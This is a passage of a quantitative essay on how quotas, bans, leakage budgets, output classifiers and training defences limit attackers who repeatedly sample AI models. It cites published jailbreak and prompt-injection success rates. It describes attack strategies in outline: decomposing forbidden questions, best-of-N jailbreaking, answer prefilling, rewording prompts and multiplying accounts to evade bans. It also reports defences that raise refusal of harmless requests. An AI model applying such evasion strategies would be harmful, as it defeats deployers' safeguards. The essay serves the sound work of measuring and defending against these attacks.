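People who favour limiting the caller start from the fact that someone is usually responsible for harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Identity verification on Claude* that responsible use of powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it". The penalties in its *Usage Policy* are graded, and Anthropic may warn a suspected violator or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. The policy also forbids obvious ways around a penalty, such as returning under another account after a ban or opening several accounts to send "identical or similar inputs" that break the rules.

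These rules forbid certain purposes but don't restrict selection itself. A user who compares 1,000 wedding speeches breaks none of them, and neither does a programmer who unknowingly selects flawed code. Only a quota limits how much either can select.

Many people use a model through another company's product, so the model's maker sees the product's traffic but not the individual users. OpenAI asks developers to attach a *safety identifier*, a string that stands for one end user, to each request. If traffic shows suspicious hacking activity above a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off that user after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the developer's whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a harsher rule for biology and chemistry. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier from all future requests to GPT-5, and developers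 must stop the blocked person from opening a new account. Yet OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers without requiring them, and lets developers send a session number for visitors who have not logged in.

Identity checks are meant to tie accounts to people. Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the policy does not cover business customers, including those who use the API (the interface programs use to call a model). These customers are the most likely to run orchestration code.

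A deployer can enforce a quota without judging the caller's intent, but most quotas reset. Suppose an account may make 100 calls a day and each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning what an attacker wants. The attacker has an even chance of success after 69 days and a 97% chance after a year. A quota that resets therefore bounds the rate of success, but the attacker's overall chance keeps rising towards certainty. A quota of 100 calls for the life of the account would hold that chance to 1 in 100, but it would also shut out an ordinary user after a day or two.

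A slower rate still helps a deployer whose defences keep improving. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it expects its filters against hacking to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it promises quick updates if someone publishes a general way past them. With an update every ten days, the attacker above gets at most 1,000 attempts at any one version, which gives a 9.5% chance of success. But if each new version is no harder to beat than the last, the attempts add up across versions as before.

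### The race between success and detection

A permanent ban can bound the lifetime total, because it ends the series of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. An attempt then ends the race with probability s + (1−s)d, either because the attacker has succeeded or because the company has banned the account. The chance that success comes first is the share of that total due to success:

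s / (s + (1−s)d).

With s = 0.001 and d = 0.05, this is about 2%. An attacker would need about 51 accounts for each success, and each account would last about 20 attempts.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failure leads to a ban | Chance that success comes first | Average accounts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 17% | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% | 51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% | about 500 |
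| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% | about 500 |

The number of accounts depends almost entirely on the ratio of d to s, so making attempts ten times less likely to succeed helps a deployer as much as making bans ten times more likely.

Bans raise the attacker's cost but do not change the average number of attempts per success, which is 1/s, or 1,000 in the main example, however many accounts share them. At one cent per call, 1,000 attempts cost $10. If each new account cost the attacker $20, the 51 accounts would add about $1,000. Fraudulent accounts matter so much to the argument because an attacker with 35 of them has an even chance of success.

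The formula also assumes that a ban takes effect before the next attempt. If a human reviewer needs a day to confirm the ban and the account can make 100 more calls before then, the attacker's chance of success rises from 2% to about 11%. With a quota of ten calls a day, it rises only to about 3%. Quotas and bans therefore work better together than alone, because the quota limits how many attempts an attacker can make during the review.

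Making bans more likely also hurts honest users. Suppose a programmer makes 5,000 innocent calls a month, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a false alarm. If one alarm is enough for a ban, the programmer has a 39% chance of losing the account that month. If the company waits for a third alarm, that chance falls to 1.4%, while the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned rises from 2% to 5.8%. Waiting looks like a good trade, and it fits the practice at both companies. OpenAI uses thresholds and warnings, and Anthropic tells users that running into a block does not in itself mean they have broken the rules. Waiting for several alarms also means that d can be much lower than the share of harmful attempts that a company's filters catch.

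### Budgets for a whole series of answers

Detection is hardest when no single call looks suspicious. Cohen's copyright proof showed that a user can recover a whole text even if every answer stays within a limit. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness with hazardous knowledge. When a program split a forbidden question about biology or chemistry into harmless-looking ones, typically over six exchanges, a safety filter raised on average between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per series. They propose limiting how much a series of answers reveals, whether or not any one answer looks dangerous.

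They start by measuring what a caller learns. Let a be the caller's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand, and b their confidence after reading the model's replies. The *leakage* is

b × ln(b/a).

On a question with four options, a caller who goes from 25% confidence to 90% gains about 1.15 nats. The factor b at the front gives most weight to knowledge the caller could act on. A rise from 10% to 90% counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. Growing confidence in a harmless answer does not count, so a deployer can mislead an attacker without using up the budget.

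Suppose the deployer can guarantee that any single reply leaks at most ε on average, whatever the question. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k replies then leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies. This term accounts for replies that reveal more together than separately, such as two numbers that must be added to get the combination of a safe. If the replies are independent given what the caller is trying to learn, the term is zero and the total leak is at most kε. The guarantee for each reply cannot rely on the caller's history, because the caller can start a new conversation at any time. To keep the total leak over k queries within a budget B, the deployer must therefore hold each reply to about B/k.

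The proposed mechanism enforces the limit by sending the model's reply only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. If the limit per query is ε and the most revealing possible reply leaks L, the deployer sends the real reply with probability ε/L, or always if ε is larger than L. With a total budget of 1 nat and a worst reply that leaks 0.5 nats, the model can answer 20% of the time if the budget covers ten queries, but only 2% if it covers 100. A caller can repeat a question after an empty reply, but the bound still holds because repeats count toward k, the number of queries. At 2%, the caller waits 50 calls on average for a real reply, which is half of the 100 calls the budget covers.

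The mechanism also restricts honest users. Where it applies, a model that answers 2% of the time is 2% as useful as before, and asking again uses up more of the user's allowance. A deployer might apply it only to sensitive subjects, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism that keeps leakage low, an honest user cannot learn much if what they want to know is close to what an attacker wants to know. The deployer would also need a value for L that covers every possible question and everything a caller might already believe, which is as hard to establish as p*, the highest chance of harm under any prompt. And k has to cover every call by one caller, but a person who opens a second account gets a second allowance.

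Companies carry out a less exact form of this review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse what users write and how they behave, and flag whole accounts or conversations for assessment. Anthropic's reviewers report that Claude Mythos 5 does something similar within a conversation. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, the model refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones added up to. It also rejected attempts to "start fresh" partway through. If a user opens a new conversation, however, the model can't take the old one into account unless the system carries over a record of it.

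### Making each attempt less likely to succeed

Lowering p works against every caller, including those the deployer cannot identify. Under the bound, making harmful samples 1,000 times rarer helps as much as cutting every caller's attempts by the same factor. Lowering p also protects people who select harmful outputs by accident, such as the programmer with the flawed code, as long as the deployer knows what flaw to look for.

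Training a model to refuse changes the base distribution itself. An output classifier leaves the model alone and steps in before its output reaches the caller. Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. The difference lies in Fable's extra safeguards. Against hacking, these work in two stages:

1. A *probe*, a detector that reads the model's internal activity as it works, screens all traffic.
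2. When the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a separate model. That model's judgement and the probe's together decide whether to block it.

In most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request then goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. As long as the classifiers keep working, a caller who attempts a hacking task 1,000 times gets 1,000 samples from Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that Fable gives an attacker nothing beyond what that model could already provide. The chance of harm per attempt falls to the older model's level, which is not zero.

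On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. They did so after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so a model can do a good deal of work before a long task looks dangerous enough to stop. The runs were also undisguised, whereas attackers would try to hide what they were doing.

How much a classifier lowers p over many attempts depends on why it misses harmful outputs. If it misses a random 1% of them, the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts. But if it misses everything phrased in a certain way, the attacker only has to find that phrasing once and can then reuse it. This is why Anthropic worries most about *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that unlock most or all hacking tasks at once. Its public contest had drawn about 100,000 attempts by June 2026 and produced no universal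 jailbreaks, though two people or teams got past the safeguards on one task each. If we treat that as a success rate of 2 in 100,000 and assume a 5% chance of a ban after each failure, an attacker would need about 2,500 accounts per success. But this rate averages over easy and hard tasks, and an attacker can choose the easy ones.

Classifiers also stop legitimate work. Anthropic's classifiers block uses that could serve either attack or defence, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. The company runs verification programmes that relax the safeguards for people with good reasons to do such work. The chance of success per attempt then depends on who is asking, so the deployer again faces the problem of knowing who the caller is.

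None of these filters helps once a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that define it, because anyone can then run the model privately without the filters. The company also can't ban accounts or cap samples, which leaves only the model's own abilities and habits to limit harm. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

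On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but they do little against someone who can try again. If every task had the average chance of success, a user would need 1.23 attempts per task on average instead of 1.10. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of fields, and reports gains in all of them, including programming. General programming skill probably carried over into hacking, and removing hacking material alone would not prevent that.

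Moonshot said it was aiming for something more modest than making attacks rare, and by its own figures it succeeded. A rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could already download something better for their purposes. But a company cannot recall a downloaded model, and anyone who has the weights can make unlimited attempts, whatever the chance of harm on each one.

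### When the deployer selects for safety

A deployer can also lower the chance of harm by drawing several samples and returning the one that looks safest. This works against an attacker who is picking out harmful outputs, but a low cap on samples per call leaves the deployer fewer to choose from.

Suppose a fraction p = 1% of samples for some prompt are harmful. A user who receives one sample per call has an even chance of seeing a harmful one within 69 calls. If the deployer instead draws four samples per call and returns the one a perfect scorer rates safest, the chance that a call returns a harmful sample falls from p to p⁴, or one in 100 million. The user then needs about 69 million calls for an even chance of seeing one.

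Real scorers make mistakes. Suppose this one fails to recognise 5% of harmful outputs and rates them like any safe output. One sample in 2,000 is then both harmful and unrecognised, and the deployer returns such outputs about as often as they occur. The user has an even chance of getting a harmful output within about 1,400 tries, which is 20 times as many as with no selection but removes nearly all of the protection a perfect scorer would give. The last column of the table shows a worse kind of error, in which the unrecognised outputs score above every safe one.

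| Samples compared per call | Tries for an even chance, perfect scorer | Scorer misses 5%, rates them like safe outputs | Scorer misses 5%, rates them highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 6,900 | 1,200 | 640 |
| 4 | 69 million | 1,400 | 350 |
| 100 | about 7 × 10¹⁹⁹ | 1,400 | 14 |

For a deployer that selects for safety, lowering the cap from four samples to one weakens protection in every column. When the scorer makes ordinary mistakes, two samples provide most of the benefit, and drawing more does no harm. When the samples it misjudges get the highest scores, as in the failures that Wachi and colleagues describe, protection peaks at two samples and by 20 is no better than with one.

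This all assumes that the deployer must return one of its samples. If it can withhold an answer, drawing a single sample works almost as well. When the same scorer is used to block outputs it flags as harmful, one harmful output gets through in 2,000 calls, and the user again needs about 1,400 tries, but about one call in 100 returns nothing.

Withholding matters more when an attacker has found a prompt that makes most samples harmful. If 90% are harmful, even a perfect scorer that must choose one of four samples will return a harmful one 66% of the time, because all four are harmful that often. A perfect scorer that can withhold all four will never return a harmful one. If the scorer misses 5% of harmful samples, withholding still lets a harmful output through on 4.5% of calls when the deployer draws one sample. The rate rises to 14% if the deployer draws four and returns any one that looks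 safe, since each call has four chances to produce a harmful output that the scorer misses.

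## How fast success rises with repeated attempts

Quotas, bans and filters all leave an attacker some number of attempts, so their value depends on how quickly success builds up over those attempts. For one goal and one fixed prompt, the formula for repeated samples gives the answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1−p)ᴺ.

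While N is much smaller than 1/p, this chance grows in proportion to N. It passes one half at about 0.7/p attempts and 95% at about 3/p. If p is 1 in 1,000, 50 attempts give a 5% chance of success and 3,000 give a 95% chance.

Researchers usually test a list of harmful requests, try each one N times and report the *success rate at N*, the share of requests that succeeded at least once. For attacks, this is called the attack success rate, or ASR@N. As N grows, this average rises much more slowly than the chance of at least one success on any single request.

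### Why the average rises slowly

Suppose a third of the goals on a list have a p of 1 in 10, a third 1 in 1,000 and a third 1 in 100,000. Most goals in the first group succeed within a few dozen attempts, most in the second within a few thousand and most in the third within a few hundred thousand. The list's overall success rate is 37% at 100 attempts per goal, 55% at 1,000, 70% at 10,000 and 88% at 100,000. If every goal had the list's average p, about 3.4%, the rate would already be 97% at 100 attempts.

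*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of spread to explain why earlier experiments had found that −ln(ASR@N) often follows a *power law*, meaning that it falls in proportion to N⁻ᵇ for some constant b. When few goals remain, −ln(ASR@N) is close to the share of goals not yet reached, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by the same number, 10ᵇ. The finding was puzzling because the chance of still having failed at a single goal after N attempts is (1−p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially and soon falls below any power law.

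The researchers examined seven small models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and attempts to make seven other models answer 159 harmful requests. The success rate on each individual problem or request followed the exponential formula. The power law came from how p varied across each set. After N attempts, the goals still unreached are mostly those with p below about 1/N. So if the share of goals with p below a small x is proportional to xᵇ, the share still unreached is proportional to N⁻ᵇ.

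The simplest case is a list whose values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average chance that all N attempts at a goal fail is then the integral of (1−p)ᴺ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(N+1), so b is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of goals near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹.

One model, Llama 3 8B, did not fit the power law. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no long tail of very hard requests, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

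### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate that spread from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method they call SABER. They assume that p varies across goals according to a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N this gives

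ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N⁻ᵅ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α plays the part of b. It describes how thickly goals cluster near p = 0, and a larger α means fewer very hard goals and a faster approach to 100%. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) For a given α, β affects only the constant in front.

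In one simulation the researchers set α = 0.4 and β = 4, which makes the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4), or 1.69. At 1,000 attempts N⁻ᵅ is 0.063, so about 11% of goals remain unreached and the success rate is about 89%. The short formula is inaccurate at small N when β is this large. At ten attempts it gives a success rate of 33%, whereas the exact average, which replaces N⁻ᵅ with Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N), gives 41%. The table uses the exact version and compares it with a list on which every goal has the same p.

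| Attempts per goal | Success rate, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | Success rate if every p were 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt draws one sample and a deployer can limit every caller to 100 samples per goal instead of 1,000, the success rate falls from 89% to 74%. Callers achieve about 157 fewer of every 1,000 goals, but they still achieve 736. To lower the success rate to 50%, the deployer would have to allow only 17 samples per goal. A cap on samples per call is less effective, because ten calls under a cap of 100 can match one call under a cap of 1,000.

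The same cut helps much more when a deployer is worried about one particular rare output. If each sample has a one in a million chance of producing that output, going from 1,000 samples to 100 lowers the chance of seeing it from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The power law describes a whole list of goals, and the easy ones are reached early whatever the limit. A cap on total samples therefore helps most against goals that are already hard to reach.

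Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges of success. They made 100 attempts per request, fitted α and extrapolated from the success rate they had measured:

ASR@1,000 ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) × (100/1,000)ᵅ.

Across the 12 combinations, SABER's forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1−p)ᴺ, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that any request that failed 100 times can never succeed, so it leaves out those that succeed only after more attempts. SABER's largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. In these tests, *best-of-n jailbreaking*, an attack that Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024, succeeded within 1,000 attempts on 93% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini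 and 98% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, according to the more generous judge.

Rankings of attacks and models based on a single attempt can also be wrong. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer plain harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

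SABER's tests extrapolate by modest factors, such as from 50 or 100 attempts to 1,000, and α and β describe one list of requests under one attack. The Beta distribution also allows goals with very small p but none with p exactly zero, so the formula's success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Real models may have goals that no number of attempts will reach, and the figures companies publish about prompt injection give some evidence on this question.

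### Prompt injection by number of attempts

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while working for its user. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instructions as though they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need to make any calls, because each agent that reads the instructions is another attempt, made on somebody else's account. A quota on the attacker's account therefore doesn't limit N.

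Anthropic gives results by number of attempts in some of its *system cards*, the reports it publishes about the testing of new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63.0% of the time. If every target had been equally easy, the formula for a single goal would give 38% at ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% at 100, which is far above it.

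Two quite different patterns fit these three success rates. In the first, the share of targets that resist every attempt falls by the same factor from 100 to 1,000 attempts as it did from 10 to 100, so 1,000 attempts would succeed on about 79% of targets. In the second, attempts never succeed on 37% of the targets, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. That would produce success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the reported figures, and attempts beyond the first hundred would add very few successes.

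Success also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

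By July 2026 the rates were much lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which reports success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts on a newer benchmark. The last column of the table gives 1 − (1−p)ᴺ, the success rate expected if all targets were equally easy.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if all targets were alike |
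|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

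The tests use different attacks and tasks, so the drop from 4.7% to 0.2% does not measure how much Claude improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. The Japanese technology site TechFeed describes the newer benchmark as a joint project of Anthropic, Gray Swan and two government institutes, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 widely effective attacks. It replaced the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Claude models had little room left to improve. Comparisons within the newer benchmark are more reliable. On that benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded about a third as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, and about a tenth as often as against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

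Fifteen attempts are too few to predict how the Opus 5 success rate would change with more attempts. The rate rose tenfold over 15 attempts, not far from the fifteenfold rise expected if it grew in proportion to the number of attempts. If attempts on each target are independent, the average rate can't grow faster than that, so it is at most 13% at 100 attempts. It could also be barely above 2% if a few weak targets account for nearly all the successes.

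Results for an earlier model offer some evidence for that second possibility. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a success rate on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark of 0.1% after one attempt and still near zero after 100. If every target had shared the same 0.1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would have succeeded on about 10% of them. The nearly flat rate suggests that attacks succeed easily on a very small number of targets and hardly ever on the rest.

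The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all the ones an attacker might use, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 2.3% of all possible scenarios are vulnerable. An attacker who can choose among thousands of websites may need only one that works.

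### Whether defences shift the curve or flatten it

A defence can slow an attacker in two ways. It can divide every p by some factor, which shifts the curve to the right. If the factor is 100, the attacker can still reach the same result with about 100 times as many attempts. Or it can reduce p to or near zero for some goals, which makes the curve flatten at a lower level. The second helps far more against a program that can easily make many attempts.

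A test with one attempt cannot show whether safeguards make every attack less likely to work or block only some attacks. VentureBeat reports that safeguards in a coding environment reduced the success rate of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. If the safeguards make every attack 3.4 times less likely to work, an attacker can make up the difference with 3.4 times as many attempts. If they stop some attacks every time and leave others untouched, repetition helps only with the others. For Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which doubled the share of targets that withstood the attacks but still left most of them compromised.

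Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, provide a longer test. They start from evidence that a model's refusals often depend on one pattern of internal activity, which many jailbreaks suppress. They find that pattern, block it and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the pattern the model now relies on, block both and repeat the process for up to ten rounds. They aim to give the model several independent ways of refusing, so that an attack that disables one still fails.

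They tested the result with best-of-n jailbreaking, making up to 7,200 attempts per request. The table compares their method with DeepRefusal, an earlier defence that trains a model to keep refusing when a single refusal pattern is blocked.

| Model | Defence | Success within 1,200 attempts | Success within 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | none | 91.4% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2-7B | DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24.0% |
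| Llama 2-7B | fail-closed training | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | none | 73.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | fail-closed training | 7.5% | 12.0% |

With fail-closed training on Llama 2-7B, the attack's success rate appears to level off. Six times as many attempts raised it by only two thirds, and the last 1,200 attempts added 0.1 percentage points. With DeepRefusal on Gemma2-2B, six times as many attempts raised the success rate sixfold, so the attack was still in the early, proportional part of the curve. A tester who stopped at 1,200 attempts on Gemma2-2B would have found a success rate nearly six times as high against fail-closed training as against DeepRefusal. By 7,200 attempts, DeepRefusal's rate was only a third lower than fail-closed training's, with no sign in the figures that it had stopped rising.

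Both defences also make the models refuse some harmless requests. On 50 harmless prompts with alarming wording, the undefended Gemma2-2B answered 98%, the fail-closed version 88% and the DeepRefusal version 34%. On Llama 2-7B, the fail-closed version answered 46%, down from 72% without a defence. Part of the flattening on Llama 2-7B may come from a general tendency to refuse anything that looks dangerous.

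The success rates at 7,200 attempts may also come from a test on only 50 requests, since they are all multiples of 2%. If so, 14% means seven requests, and a single request separates 14% from 12%. The test also can't distinguish a request with a p of one in a million from one with a p of zero, because 7,200 attempts would almost certainly all fail in both cases. It can therefore show that the curve levels off over a few thousand attempts, which matters against most attackers, but not that it stays level after that.

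The choice of attack may also matter more than the number of attempts. Coalson and Hong tested another attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. It succeeded on at most 5.5% of requests against the fail-closed versions of three models. It succeeded on 84–88% against the fail-closed version of Llama3-8B, even though that version had the lowest average attack success rate of any model in their main tests. An attacker who queries adaptively can look for a weakness like this one instead of repeating an attack that has stopped working.

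### From one caller to a whole deployment

The curves so far cover repeated attempts at a list of known goals. A deployer must also consider the enormous variety of queries that its users send, most of them only once. The bound on its whole traffic depends on the average p across those queries, and a few very dangerous queries can account for most of that average without appearing in any test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst queries will be. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. This is p again, for one query and one behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour is

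1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ).

This can be high even when every single p is low.

The forecast draws on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test set of a few hundred or a few thousand.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p). Theory suggests that, among the most dangerous queries, this score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
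3. Fit the line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

In terms of p, the straight line means that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved over a tenfold increase, so under the power law it should halve again with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A developer who asked the first 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answer, even though the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about one time in ten.

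Jones and colleagues tested this with simulated attempts to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider set of tests, which used as few as 100 queries to make a forecast, the figure was 72%. An error of a factor of ten is large enough to confuse a probability of one in 100 with one in 1,000. The method tended to err towards caution, underestimating the true probability only 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, underestimated it 72% of the time.

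The forecasts cover at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, while a popular assistant receives billions. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. That assumption fails when an attacker reads the answers and changes approach, or when ordinary users find new uses for a model. The method is therefore much better suited to forecasting accidental harm and crude automated attacks than attacks by a determined person.

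Most of the experiments also replaced the elicitation probability with the chance that the model gives one exact sentence as its answer, which is easier to compute. This misses most of the thousands of ways a model can give the same dangerous information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* offers a more direct method called *importance sampling*. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the copy and weight each harmful sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This is a density ratio like the one used to measure selection, and it corrects exactly for the alteration. Five hundred samples from the copy are enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000, while 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer.

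*Estimating Tail Risks* uses these estimates to forecast the worst of n new queries. If a fraction F of tested queries have a p at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. When 30% of a set of 7,725 queries were tested, this formula predicted the risk in the other 70% well. If no tested query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any n, so forecasts for much larger deployments need an extrapolation like the one Jones and colleagues use.

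The same work shows how much an estimate for one prompt can depend on its wording. The researchers had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, keeping its meaning and making no attempt to get around refusals. Rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, p rose from about one in a million to 19%. For an even chance of success, a caller would have needed about 700,000 attempts with the original wording but only four with the best rewording. The success rate from repeating a fixed prompt is thus a lower limit on what the same number of varied attempts can achieve, and can be far below it.

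### What would settle the question

To tell a shift from a flattening, a tester needs the number of successes for each goal, over enough attempts for the two curves to diverge. On log-log axes, the share of goals still unreached falls in a straight line if it follows a power law, but levels off if some goals are out of reach. Published results usually give an average at two or three values of N, which is too few to show either shape.

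The missing experiment for Opus 4.5 would be small. One explanation predicts success on 79% of targets within 1,000 attempts each, and the other predicts 63%. With 100 targets, chance would move the result by about five percentage points, so the test would probably tell the two explanations apart. It would take 100,000 attempts, or $1,000 at one cent each, though a long agent task costs considerably more than a cent. Running the test with and without a defence would show which part of the curve the defence changes.

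Such a test also needs an unusually accurate judge, because the judge's mistakes accumulate with attempts just as successes do. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless answer in 100, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still have a reported success rate of 63% at 100 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each without changing the wording, and scored the answers with two judges. One judge counted any answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase as a success. The other was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Neither found any successes after one attempt per request, but after 100 attempts the first reported success on every request and the second on half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

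A judge for a test with 1,000 attempts per goal would need a false alarm rate well below 1 in 1,000. In practice, people can instead check each goal's apparent successes until they find a real one. Fixing the number of attempts also matters when comparing attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on another model, Vicuna-7B. The first attack led by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 responses and the second had one. It trailed by 50 points when each had at most five, although the researchers had also changed how it searched.

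The attempts should come from people or programs that adapt, because a success curve that has flattened under one repeated attack may rise again when the attacker changes method. No forecast based on a fixed set of attacks can rule this out. A tester could give skilled attackers the same number of attempts and see whether they achieve goals that were not reached by repeating one attack.

The answer would affect where a deployer should set a limit on attempts. If the first explanation for Opus 4.5 is right, cutting an attacker from 1,000 attempts to 100 protects about 16% of the targets, and cutting to ten protects another 29%. If the second is right, a limit of 100 protects no additional targets, and even a limit of 40 leaves the attacker with a 60% success rate, when the maximum is 63%. Only a much tighter limit would help, such as five attempts, which would hold the rate to about 20%.

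## How well users and orchestration code can tell a good output from a bad one

The success rate at N counts a goal as reached if any of N outputs succeeds, but the user or orchestration code benefits only by picking out a successful one. If one wedding speech in 100 is excellent, a user who draws 500 will almost certainly get at least one excellent speech. If they can't tell which speeches are excellent, however, they will still choose a lesser one 99 times out of 100.

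### What a verifier can and cannot add

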